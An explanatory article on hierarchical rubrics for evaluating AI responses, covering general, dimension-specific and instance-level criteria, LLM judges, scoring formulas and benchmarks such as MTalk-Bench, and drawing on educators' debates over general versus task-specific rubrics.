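# Hierarchical rubrics for evaluating AI responses: general, dimension-specific and instance-level criteria

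## Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric is a set of criteria for judging a piece of work, together with the rules for scoring the work on them. A criterion is one requirement or quality, such as "the explanation is free of factual errors". AI researchers borrowed rubrics from the grading of student essays, lab reports and talks, and use them to grade the text that large language models (LLMs) produce. A hierarchical rubric combines criteria that apply to every response in an evaluation, criteria that apply to one ability or field, and criteria that apply to a single prompt, meaning the question or instruction given to the model.

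In the strict educational sense, a rubric lists the criteria for grading and describes what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each one. A bare checklist lacks these descriptions, as does a scale from "poor" to "excellent" that explains neither word. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from nine countries and the European Union, similarly defines a rubric as a set of discrete scoring levels, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet.

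Most AI researchers use "rubric" more loosely and also count a list of yes-or-no checks as one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives rubrics four defining properties. The criteria are explicit and in plain language, they have a structure, they divide into independent units, and different evaluators can check each unit and reach the same result. The last property is more of an aspiration, since judges disagree about many criteria that look easy to check.

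### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, or run code to see whether it works. But an open-ended question has too many acceptable answers to list. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A good answer could take two sentences or two paragraphs, and could open with the danger or with a safer painkiller, so a search for one fixed phrase would fail most good answers. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE have a similar weakness, because they measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference text. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that such methods can miss the meaning of specialised text and don't explain their grades.

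People can grade these answers, but an AI judge costs far less. In the same study, published by the research institute RAND, administrative assistants needed about five hours each to grade 47 school essays, at a cost of $300 per grader. The model GPT-4.1 graded the same essays in 10 seconds for about 19 cents, and its grades were closer to those of expert graders than the assistants' grades were. The accuracy result is tentative because only three assistants took part, but the cost gap would remain large even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

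Evaluators therefore use an LLM judge for much of this work. An LLM judge is a language model that applies a rubric to another model's response. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts LLM judges for items that no program can verify, as long as evaluators compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

### One grade, several grades or a checklist

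A judge can grade the warfarin answer in three formats. With a holistic criterion, the judge gives the whole answer a single grade, say 4 out of 6. With analytic criteria, it grades each quality separately, perhaps giving 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 3 out of 5 for clarity. With binary criteria, which Chen and colleagues call atomic, it answers yes or no to small propositions such as "the response includes a warning about bleeding".

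Graded scales need anchors, which are descriptions of what earns a given score. The essays in the RAND study came with a holistic scale from 1 to 6, with a paragraph describing each score. An essay that earns a 6 shows "clear and consistent mastery", with apt evidence, a clear order of ideas, varied vocabulary and few errors. An essay that earns a 3 has at least one listed weakness, such as inadequate examples or lapses in coherence.

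Good anchors describe things that a grader can observe. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on open-source software for rubric grading, contrasts "The response cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" with a sentence that merely calls the research excellent. Two graders can count sources and get the same number, but each has their own idea of excellence. Observable anchors can still reward the wrong things, since a grader who follows this one faithfully will give credit for three irrelevant papers.

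The choice of format also changes how reliable a judge looks. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels for six criteria. One is binary (factual accuracy), four use graded scales (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity), and one sorts responses by length. The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of cases, but matched the exact grade on the four scales in only 38% to 58%. It was within one step of the reference grade 85% to 93% of the time. Because only one criterion was binary, it is unclear whether factual accuracy was easier to judge because of the yes-or-no format or because of the quality itself.

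Splitting a rubric into smaller units does not always improve judging. Dev and colleagues compared a judge that received a whole rubric in one prompt with a procedure in which a model first split the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria, and the procedure with splitting did consistently worse. Their judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the splitting was automatic, so the result is little evidence about checks that an expert writes from scratch. But Chen and colleagues cite a separate study with a similar result for tasks where completeness matters, because a judge that looks at one small item at a time can overlook what is missing from the whole.

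Chen and colleagues classify rubrics by structure and by content. On the structural side they record the format (holistic, analytic or atomic) and whether the judge grades the final output or the reasoning steps that led to it. They regard holistic scales as a precursor of rubrics, because a single overall grade does not separate one quality from another. On the content side they ask where the criteria come from:

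- *Task-grounded* criteria come from the assignment itself, for example a word limit in the user's instructions.
- *Behavior-grounded* criteria come from what models have actually produced, for example a list of errors in earlier responses.
- *Knowledge-grounded* criteria come from outside standards and facts, such as legal statutes or financial guidelines.

They class HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, among the atomic rubrics for final outputs. They report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, nearly ten per conversation.

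### What the judge receives and returns

Most rubric grading is pointwise, meaning that the judge scores one response at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for each method. Its pointwise prompt tells the judge to rate a response's helpfulness, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10 and to write out its reasoning before the score. A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either response is good, so an evaluator who wants to know how far a model meets a standard needs pointwise scores.

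Dev and colleagues divide their basic judge prompt into fixed and variable parts. The grading instruction and the scale with its descriptions stay the same throughout a benchmark, while the question and the response change with each item. This division no longer holds when each question has its own criteria, because the rubric then changes too. In one of their benchmarks, on specialised biology, each question has its own list of 1 to 22 criteria.

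Evaluators sometimes also give the judge a reference answer, a response known to be good. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a test in which judges scored responses one at a time from 1 to 5. Averaged over 11 open-source judge models, the response that people preferred received the higher score 67.8% of the time without a reference and 73.6% of the time with one. A reference answer is a kind of prompt-specific guidance, but the judge must still decide which of its features matter.

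The judge's output depends on the rubric's format. Ragas, an evaluation toolkit that *RubriX* (2026) describes, has the judge return the score whose description fits best, along with written feedback. *RubriX* also shows that the prompt may not have room for a whole scale. Qwen3-8B, a small judge model with room for about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), could hold at most 20 level descriptions of 1,500 tokens each. In Autorubric, the judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" for each binary criterion, plus a sentence or two that cites the response. Each criterion gets its own call to the model so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on another, which means that ten criteria and three judges require thirty calls. The explanations help people audit the verdicts, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may compose them after reaching its verdict, and that they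 do not replace human review.

A simple calculation turns yes-or-no verdicts into a score. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, follow the HealthBench method, in which each criterion carries points, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria that the response meets}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

Suppose a warning about bleeding earns 5 points, advice to ask a pharmacist earns 3, and recommending a dose of ibuprofen loses 4. A response that gives the warning and recommends a dose, but doesn't mention a pharmacist, scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. When a criterion describes a fault, marking it "met" lowers the score.

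The order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can also bias an LLM judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled five possible scores, with each appearing equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. On datasets with several responses per prompt, reordering the scores changed the top-ranked response for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Averaging over a few random orders removes much of the problem for strongly biased judges. For these judges, three orders improved agreement with human raters about two-thirds as much as ten did.

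Researchers measure agreement between judges in two main ways. Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, and it flatters them when one verdict is common: two judges who each pass 90% of responses at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by counting only agreement beyond chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges grade three research systems on 931 binary criteria, the judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, yet kappa was only 0.53. For graded scales researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement of three steps more than a disagreement of one. A high kappa still leaves open whether the judges are right,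 since two models can share a mistake.

### The same criteria for every prompt, or new ones for each

Everything so far leaves a choice open: an evaluator can apply the same criteria to every prompt or write new ones for each. Here are two criteria for the warfarin answer:

- *Reusable:* "The response includes a warning about any serious danger in what the user proposes."
- *Prompt-specific:* "The response includes a warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin."

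The reusable criterion could serve for thousands of prompts about medicines, electrical repairs or mountain hikes. But the judge has to work out what the danger is, and one that misses the interaction may pass an answer that mentions only an upset stomach. The prompt-specific criterion states the danger, so even a weak judge can apply it. However, it can't be reused for other prompts, and someone with the right knowledge has to write it. If that person makes a mistake, every judge that applies the criterion will repeat it. Educators debated general and task-specific rubrics well before language models existed.

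Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in AI evaluation, between fixed dimensions that apply across prompts and criteria adapted to each instance. Dhole and Agichtein used a finer, three-level division of HealthBench's criteria in an experiment. Five broad criteria cover accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following. Another 37 each apply to many conversations, and the rest apply to single conversations. Qwen models acting as judges distinguished physicians' responses from deliberately bad ones most often when they used the conversation-specific criteria. With broader criteria, they frequently marked both responses as satisfactory, which produced ties.

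The test's design favours that outcome, because Dhole and Agichtein made the bad responses by instructing a model to satisfy the criteria of other, randomly chosen conversations. Many of these responses would be respectable medical prose that answers the wrong question, a fault that broad criteria miss but conversation-specific ones catch. Bad answers in ordinary use also fail in other ways.

Reusable criteria have the advantage of providing a common standard. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should use the same criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare models. Prompt-specific criteria can satisfy that rule, because every model's answer to the warfarin question is graded on the same checks. But scores are harder to compare across prompts. A model might earn 0.7 on both the warfarin question and a question about tax law, but if the two rubrics have no criteria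 in common, the equal scores don't guarantee that the answers are equally good.

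## The three levels and how to tell them apart

The levels of a hierarchical rubric differ in scope, the set of prompts a criterion applies to. A general criterion applies to every prompt in the evaluation. A dimension-specific criterion applies to every prompt that tests one ability, aspect of quality or field, such as health advice. An instance-level criterion applies to a single prompt. Researchers also call instance-level criteria sample-specific, query-specific or prompt-specific.

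A judge needs all the criteria that cover the prompt at hand. For a prompt $p$, the rubric is therefore a union of sets:

$$R(p) = G \;\cup\; \bigcup_{d \in D(p)} S_d \;\cup\; I_p$$

- $R(p)$ is the complete rubric for the prompt.
- $G$ is the set of general criteria, which is the same for every prompt.
- $D(p)$ is the set of dimensions that the prompt tests. It may contain one dimension, several or none.
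- $S_d$ is the set of criteria for dimension $d$.
- $I_p$ is the set of criteria that someone wrote for this prompt alone.
- The symbol $\cup$ joins sets and keeps only one copy of a criterion that appears in more than one of them.

Two questions about health share the general criteria $G$ and the health-specific criteria $S_{\text{health}}$, and differ only in their instance-level criteria $I_p$. A question about health and one about tax share only $G$.

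A criterion's level depends on the evaluation it is used in. For example, "the response includes a warning about any dangerous treatment" is dimension-specific in a benchmark that mixes medicine, tax and travel, but general in a benchmark of only medical questions, because there it applies to every prompt.

### The warfarin question at three levels

A user asks a chatbot whether their father, who takes warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a cold. The question belongs to a mixed benchmark and tests one dimension, health advice. An evaluator might grade the answer on eight yes-or-no criteria:

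| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| General | The response answers the user's question. |
| General | The response is free of contradictions. |
| Dimension-specific | The response includes a warning about any serious danger in the treatment that the user proposes. |
| Dimension-specific | The response refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist if the decision needs one. |
| Instance-level | The response includes advice that the father should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor approves it. |
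| Instance-level | The response includes the reason, which is a higher risk of bleeding. |
| Instance-level | The response offers paracetamol as an alternative, at the lowest dose that controls the pain. |
| Instance-level | The response includes advice to check cold and flu remedies with a pharmacist before buying them. |

The instance-level criteria need information from outside the prompt. The advice on ibuprofen and paracetamol follows the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, and the advice on cold remedies follows *ANT006 Warfarin*, a patient leaflet from Royal United Hospitals Bath. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* measured the danger of combining blood thinners with painkillers of ibuprofen's class. It compared the records of 3,177 people prescribed blood thinners alone with those of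 3,177 similar people prescribed both. The rate of major bleeding was 2.77 times as high in the second group.

An answer that approves ibuprofen as long as the father eats something with it meets both general criteria but fails the other six, so it scores 2/8, or 0.25. A better answer rules out ibuprofen unless a doctor approves it, explains the risk of bleeding and refers the user to a pharmacist, but offers no alternative and doesn't mention cold remedies. It scores 6/8, or 0.75. Breaking down the first answer's score by level is more informative than the total because it shows that the answer is relevant and coherent but fails every criterion that requires medical knowledge.

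The example also gives credit twice for the same fact, a common flaw in layered rubrics. An answer that warns about bleeding meets both a dimension-specific and an instance-level criterion. The union in the formula doesn't prevent this because the two criteria are worded differently. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several fields of thought, doesn't allow two criteria to grade the same information. An evaluator who followed that rule here could drop the dimension-specific criterion for this prompt, but the health score would then be based on different criteria for different questions.

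### MTalk-Bench

The clearest statement of the three-level scheme comes from Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, a benchmark for speech-to-speech models, which take spoken input and reply in speech. They credit the idea to Linda Suskie's textbook on assessing students. Each test item is a conversation of several turns, and the last reply depends on what the user said earlier. The benchmark has three dimensions, with 90 conversations in each:

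- *Semantic information* is the meaning of the words.
- *Paralinguistic information* is what the voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, intonation and pace.
- *Ambient sound* covers background noise and the presence of other speakers.

Native English speakers recorded the users' lines. They acted out emotions for the paralinguistic items, and the researchers mixed in sounds such as thunder for the ambient items.

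Each response is judged on 7 to 9 yes-or-no criteria. In the prompts for the AI judges, two are general, two are specific to the dimension, and four or five are specific to the conversation. The table paraphrases the shared criteria and gives examples of the instance-level ones.

| | Semantic | Paralinguistic | Ambient sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Is on topic; is grammatical and easy to understand | Is on topic; is grammatical and easy to understand | Responds to the audio input; is grammatical and easy to understand |
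| Dimension-specific | Uses information from earlier turns; avoids contradictions | Identifies cues in the user's voice; adapts to them | Shows awareness of background sounds; stays appropriate despite noise |
| Instance-level | Works out that "them" means the user's family; uses the bullet points that the user requested | Acknowledges that the user now sounds worried; avoids celebratory language | Takes account of the thunder; offers an alternative such as moving indoors |

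All the instance-level examples come from versions of one conversation, in which a user wants help with a barbecue invitation and worries about the weather. The wording is much the same in each version, but the instance-level criteria change with the ability being tested. So whoever writes these criteria needs to know which ability the item tests, as well as what the user said.

The general criterion about staying on topic does not apply to the ambient items, where the judge's prompt replaces it with one about responding to the audio input. Only the criterion on grammar and clarity has the same wording for all items.

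The paralinguistic criteria have a different problem because they seem to cover only part of their dimension. Of its 90 conversations, 53 test whether a model understands vocal cues and 37 test whether it can produce them, for example by speaking slowly on request. Both criteria in the table concern cues in the user's voice, so they seem to have little bearing on a request for slow speech.

A language model drafted the instance-level criteria from each conversation and a goal such as "emotional fidelity", and trained annotators reviewed the drafts. The annotators accepted a criterion only if it fitted its dimension and didn't repeat a general one. They rewrote vague criteria and discarded those that couldn't be checked with a yes-or-no question. They reviewed more than 1,350 criteria and accepted about 92%. The judges' prompts contain fewer than ten shared criteria, so almost all the writing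 and checking went into the instance-level ones.

The score for one conversation is the share of its criteria that the response meets, and a model's final score is the average over all conversations:

$$q = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n} \qquad\qquad Q = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_K}{K}$$

In the first formula, $x_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $n$ is the number of criteria for the conversation. In the second, $q_1$ to $q_K$ are the scores for the $K$ conversations. A response that meets six of nine criteria scores 0.67. Every criterion has equal weight whatever its level, so when five of the nine are instance-level, they account for more than half of the possible score.

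Both people and AI judges applied the rubrics. The 112 human annotators made 2,160 assessments, and Du and colleagues kept 1,599 after removing careless or off-task work. The tests took place in 2025, so the ranking is of historical interest only, but the scores show why dimensions are hard to compare. GPT-4o Realtime, which came first with human judges, scored 88.6 out of 100 on the semantic items, 73.8 on the paralinguistic ones and 69.7 on ambient sound. It may well have been worse at handling sound, but most of the criteria also changed with the dimension, and stricter criteria would have produced the same drop.

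To test whether the ranking depended on particular criteria, the researchers removed some at random, ranked the models again on the rest, and repeated this 5,000 times for each setting. The Spearman correlation between the new rankings and the original stayed above 0.95, where 1 means two rankings are identical.

The test shows that the ranking doesn't depend on a few criteria, but it is not evidence for having three levels. Removing criteria at random normally leaves a mixture of all three levels, so the test can't show whether one would have been enough. The models were also far apart, with human scores from about 33 to 77, and with gaps that wide the ranking stays the same even after many criteria are removed.

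Two analyses in the paper's appendices don't settle the question either, because both use scores that pool the levels. One breaks the scores down by nine capabilities, such as reasoning or the understanding of vocal cues. The other takes pairs of models and checks whether a judge's rubric totals favour the same model as that judge's direct comparison. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.59 for human judges and reached 0.68 for GPT-4o Realtime. Ranking the models separately on the general criteria and on the instance-level criteria would have been more informative.

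The paper is also inconsistent about whether rubrics help judges agree. According to the main text, people and AI judges agreed more when they used rubrics than when they compared two models directly, but an appendix reports lower agreement with rubrics "across the board".

A criterion about tone of voice is of little use to a judge that can't reliably hear tone, even if the criterion's scope is clear. On the paralinguistic items, Gemini-2.5-Pro's rubric scores produced a ranking that correlated 0.44 with the human ranking when the model listened to the audio, and 0.86 when it read transcripts with written notes about laughter and tone.

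### Concreteness, decomposition and priority

Whether a criterion is instance-level is separate from how concrete it is, though the two are easy to confuse because the usual examples of instance-level criteria are also concrete. "The response is under 300 words" is very concrete, but an evaluator can apply it to every prompt. "The response deals sensibly with the father's cold" applies to only one prompt, and two judges could interpret it quite differently.

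In real benchmarks, too, a criterion can be written for one task and still be loosely worded. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of AI research assistants, has 4,014 task-specific criteria, or about 20 per task, but only around 40% specify a number, an event or a named document. Some of the looseness is deliberate. When a task asks for recommendations, many different answers can be good, so the criteria concern the depth of the comparison and the user's constraints.

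Concrete criteria still tend to have a narrow scope, because making a criterion more concrete often makes it wrong for some of the prompts it used to cover. Under the *GIM* guidelines, contributors should replace a criterion about clear formatting with "Uses a bullet-point list", and include the answer in a criterion such as "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". The criterion about side AB makes sense for only one geometry problem. The one about bullet points could apply to every prompt, but it would then penalise a good letter of condolence.

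A criterion's heading doesn't reliably show its scope either. *CriticGen* (2026), a method for producing feedback on AI answers, sorts its criteria under three fixed headings (subjective quality, objective correctness and consistency of reasoning), but a model writes new criteria for every case. *Audio MultiChallenge*, a later benchmark of spoken dialogue, organises its test around four abilities, but its 1,712 criteria are specific to its 452 conversations.

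Criteria that are general in scope can also carry a narrower label. *MultiTalk* (2026) tests speech models in conversations with several people, using 14 or 15 graded criteria per sample. Four or five of these depend on the model's role. The other ten apply to every sample, so they are general in scope, but the paper lists only four of them under "general" and six under "multi-party".

Decomposition means splitting a requirement into smaller ones, often in the form of a tree. Whether an item is general or instance-level depends on how widely the tree applies, not on the item's position in it. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate published AI research, has a separate tree for each of its 20 papers. Each tree took several weeks to write with help from one of the paper's original authors. Together, the trees end in 8,316 small requirements, an average of more than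 400 per paper. Every item, from the broadest outcome at the top to the smallest check at the bottom, is instance-level because its tree serves only one paper. DEER, a benchmark of research reports, uses one fixed tree throughout, so its items have a wider scope.

An evaluator could split the warfarin rubric's criterion about doctors and pharmacists in the same way, into "the response names the right professional" and "the response includes the symptoms that need urgent care". Both parts would still apply to every health question, so they would still be dimension-specific.

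Priority is how much a criterion matters. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), another benchmark of AI research assistants, has a separate rubric for each prompt, so all its criteria are instance-level, but it divides them into mandatory and optional ones. Mandatory criteria carry weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, and optional ones carry weights from −3 to 3. In the warfarin rubric, the advice against ibuprofen should be mandatory, while the advice about cold remedies could be optional, even though both are at the same level.

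Some benchmarks combine priority with decomposition. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which tests AI agents that search the web, each task has a tree whose branches are either critical or non-critical. The benchmark reports the average score and the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion. The scope is always one task, regardless of a branch's depth or critical status. *LifeSearch* explicitly treats these properties as independent, because its annotators separately record how objective a criterion is, whether the user stated it, and how much weight it carries.

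Inconsistent use of the word "granularity" adds to the confusion. Chen and colleagues use it for the choice between holistic, analytic and atomic formats, while Dhole and Agichtein use it for differences in scope.

### Hard cases

The same criterion can belong to any of the three levels, depending on which prompts it covers. "The response cites its sources" would be general in a benchmark of research reports. In a mixed benchmark, it would apply only to the research questions and be dimension-specific. If one user asks for sources and the evaluator adds the criterion to that prompt alone, it is instance-level. Readers can't tell the level from the wording, so the evaluator has to state which prompts the criterion covers.

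If the evaluator of a mixed benchmark makes the requirement for references a general criterion, a birthday poem will fail it. One remedy is to let the judge mark a criterion as not applicable, as *MultiTalk* does. By default, Rao and Callison-Burch's software leaves out criteria that the judge can't assess and reduces the denominator. A response that meets six of eight criteria scores 0.75, but if the judge marks one of the two failed criteria as not applicable, the score rises to 6/7, or about 0.86.

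This remedy creates a loophole if the decision about whether sources are necessary depends on the response. A model that avoids factual claims has nothing to cite, so it could be exempted from a criterion that a more informative model has to meet. It is safer to decide from the prompt, before anyone sees the responses.

"The response is in the language that the user requested" is a general criterion because an evaluator writes it once and applies it to every prompt, even though the right language changes from prompt to prompt. When a user requests German, the judge works out that the answer must be in German. If the evaluator instead attaches "the response is in German" to that one prompt, the new criterion is instance-level. Turning a shared criterion into a concrete check like this is called instantiation.

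The same criterion can also inflate scores. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 prompts specify a language, and responses to the other 950 pass automatically. A model that ignores every language request would still pass 95% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by applying the criterion only to those 50 prompts, which makes it dimension-specific, with "language requests" as the dimension.

When a prompt tests two dimensions, the formula includes the criteria for both, but these may miss the most important quality. Suppose the user is frightened because the father has already taken two ibuprofen tablets. The question now tests health advice and emotional support. The most important quality may be a calm tone that doesn't play down the danger, and neither set of criteria is likely to include it. An evaluator could add it as an instance-level criterion or, if many prompts have this combination, create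 a new dimension for them.

Du and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each conversation one main target. One model labels a draft conversation with every ability it might test, another picks the most prominent one, and people resolve any conflict between that choice and the intended target. This keeps the rubrics tidy, but they miss some criteria when a real conversation makes several demands at once.

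Some criteria fall between the levels. The 37 shared criteria in Dhole and Agichtein's experiment each cover a cluster of medical conversations, which is narrower than a whole field and wider than one prompt. The formula can treat each cluster as a separate dimension. In the warfarin example, an evaluator could add criteria for questions about blood thinners, and the prompt would then belong to two dimensions, one inside the other.

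When a dimension contains only one prompt, its criteria have the same scope as instance-level ones. A practical way to tell them apart is to imagine adding another prompt of the same kind, since only a dimension-specific criterion would automatically cover it.

*CriticGen* uses criteria that are even more specific than instance-level ones. The rubric in the formula for $R(p)$ depends only on the prompt, but *CriticGen*'s model writes criteria for each pair of question and answer, aimed at the mistakes that answer may contain. Two answers to the warfarin question could therefore be graded on different criteria. This is reasonable for feedback, since writers want to hear about the faults in their own drafts, but the scores can't be used to rank two models fairly.

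Criteria can also change level during a benchmark's development. An early design for *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) had seven universal criteria, further criteria for each type of prompt, and yes-or-no checks for each task. An expert reviewer merged the upper two levels into five criteria, each graded from 0 to 3, that apply to every task. The material specific to each type of prompt moved into the yes-or-no checks.

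## What educators learned about general and task-specific rubrics

Du and colleagues credit their three levels to a textbook by Linda Suskie, who writes about assessing college students. Suskie's advice is part of a long argument among educators over whether each assignment should have its own rubric or one rubric should serve many assignments.

Educators' terms don't quite match those of AI evaluation. A task-specific rubric serves one assignment, so its criteria are instance-level. A general rubric uses what Arter and McTighe's *Glossary of Assessment Terms* calls generic criteria, which can score work on many related tasks. One example is a rubric for mathematical problem solving that works whatever the problem is about. In a benchmark that mixes mathematics with medicine and travel, those criteria would be dimension-specific rather than general.

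### Why many educators prefer general rubrics

James Popham, a testing specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized task-specific rubrics in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), using an example in the style of the national tests of the time. Students see a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and have to identify the materials that had to be invented before such bottles could be widely used. Popham accepted the question but objected that every criterion in the rubric concerned the correct reading of that one picture, so a teacher could learn from it what a good answer about vacuum bottles contains, but not what to teach.

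Popham argued that teachers set a demanding task to measure a skill, and that any skill worth teaching shows up in many different tasks. A student can demonstrate impromptu speaking on dozens of topics, for example. The score should therefore reflect the skill, and the criteria should describe qualities that good work shares across those tasks. He had seen teachers instead drill students in the particular multistep solution that a mathematics test required. Those students may do well on that test but poorly on a different test of the same skill.

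Generally worded criteria aren't enough to measure a skill, because students' results depend heavily on which task they get. *Educational Assessment*, a report on proposals for a national examination system in the United States, treats this "task specificity" as a central problem in designing such a system. A teacher can grade one essay for organisation and evidence, but the student might have organised another one badly. A claim about the skill therefore needs several tasks as well as suitable criteria.

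Another reason for general rubrics is that students can reuse the criteria. Suskie (2016) quotes Susan Brookhart, a leading writer on rubrics, who argues that students who see the same rubric each time they do the same kind of work will learn what good essays or good solutions have in common. If each assignment has a new rubric, they are more likely to focus on getting that assignment done. Students benefit from reusing criteria only if they read the rubric and the criteria describe what makes work good. Popham was equally critical of rubrics that call the best work "superior" and describe the next level in slightly less glowing words. He wrote that teachers and students learn from them only that really good responses are really good.

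A task-specific rubric can also be hard to share with students because it may give away the answer. If an exam question is about the causes of a war and the rubric lists them, the teacher has to keep the rubric secret until after the exam. Students can use a criterion such as "supports each cause with evidence" while they prepare, because it doesn't reveal the causes.

Suskie (2018), in *Should rubrics be assignment-specific?*, restated the case for general rubrics in reply to Denise Krane, a writing teacher who thought rubrics should ideally be specific to the assignment. Suskie called the idea "flat-out wrong" and reported that the experts in a literature review, including Brookhart and the psychologist Samuel Messick, unanimously preferred general rubrics. But the review covered only some of the experts in the field, and some of the writers below disagree. Suskie usefully advised teachers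 to list the qualities of good writing, such as focus and organisation, instead of the parts of the assignment, such as "opening paragraph" and "second paragraph".

Popham's own model rubric shows a drawback of general criteria. It covers an exercise in which students calculate averages from raw data, present them in a graph and draw a conclusion. The rubric has three levels for the graph. The top level requires a "completely accurate task-prescribed graph" with an appropriate title and labels, and the middle level requires almost the same. At the bottom level, the graph is inaccurate and fewer than half of the labels are appropriate. The phrase "task-prescribed" lets one rubric cover bar, pie and line graphs, but the teacher has to fill in the right type from the assignment, a form of instantiation that Popham had no name for.

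However, a badly inaccurate graph with mostly correct labels fits none of the three descriptions, and two teachers could reasonably give it different scores. Popham accepted that his rubric would not make everyone score identically. He advised teachers to choose better instruction over agreement among scorers when they can't have both, though a test developer would often choose agreement.

### Messick's distinction between tasks and constructs

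Much of the case for general rubrics goes back to Messick, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States. Messick (1992) contrasted task-driven with construct-driven assessment in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*. The journal *Educational Researcher* published a version with the same title in March 1994.

A construct is the ability or quality that a score should measure, such as mathematical reasoning. In task-driven assessment, the examiner starts from a worthwhile task and grades how well the student performs it. In construct-driven assessment, the examiner first decides which ability matters, then which behaviour would reveal it and which tasks would bring out that behaviour. Messick writes in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that a theory of the construct should guide both the choice of tasks and the scoring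 rubric.

The 1995 paper describes two main ways in which a score can fail to measure its construct:

- *Construct underrepresentation* means that the assessment is too narrow and leaves out something important.
- *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores go up or down for reasons that have nothing to do with the construct. A history test with needlessly difficult sentences is too hard for poor readers who know the history. A reading test is too easy for someone who already knows the passage.

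Both faults can occur in the warfarin rubric. Suppose the construct is knowledge of drug safety. If the evaluator keeps only the two general criteria, on relevance and contradictions, the rubric underrepresents the construct because it leaves out the danger. If the evaluator adds a criterion for a friendly tone, a cold but accurate answer loses points for something unrelated to knowledge of drug safety. Tone would be relevant if the construct were the ability to help worried patients. Messick gives a similar example from mathematics, where skill in communicating ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. An evaluator therefore has to name the construct before deciding whether a criterion belongs in the rubric.

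*Module 12 Various Rubric Examples*, a training handout by the Michigan Assessment Consortium, applies similar reasoning to general and task-specific criteria. A rubric with general criteria defines the skill, so a score is a direct judgment of it, whereas task-specific criteria require the reader to infer the skill from the total.

That is often true, but a narrow criterion can still come from a well-defined construct. Moskal and Leydens (2000) give an example in *Scoring Rubric Development*, though they don't use it to make this point. In a mathematics problem, Dena lists 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49, and thinks these are all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5. Her friend Nakisha disagrees. Students must decide who is right and explain why. For the top grade, a student must choose Nakisha and make clear that there are more numbers between 3.4 and 3.5. A student who chooses Nakisha but thinks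 the list of numbers is finite earns only partial credit.

This rubric is task-specific, since it contains a character's name. It is also construct-driven, because it separates students who understand decimals from students who guessed the right girl. A criterion can also be general but unrelated to the construct being assessed. Spelling, for example, can be scored on every assignment in a school, but Moskal and Leydens warn that if a mathematics rubric includes it, the score partly measures grammar. Where a criterion comes from is therefore a separate matter from how many tasks it covers, and Messick's argument is mainly about where it comes from.

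Authentic Education, an organisation that trains teachers, suggests testing a rubric by trying to imagine work that meets every criterion but fails at its purpose. If such work is easy to imagine, the criteria are wrong. For example, a story could have perfect spelling and grammar but bore everyone who reads it. Examiners who scored only spelling and grammar would agree closely, because errors are easy to count, but their scores wouldn't show who can write good stories. Criteria that require a particular technique can have the same problem. Eye contact often helps a speaker, but requiring it would penalise good speakers on the radio.

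### Why others defend task-specific rubrics

Popham conceded that task-specific criteria make scoring faster and scorers much more likely to agree, which is their main advantage. He suspected that commercial test publishers used them for this reason. He also thought that detailed scoring rules generally increase agreement, which is why early rubrics for high-stakes state examinations were so long. An examiner with a list of acceptable materials for a vacuum bottle needs little judgment and probably little training.

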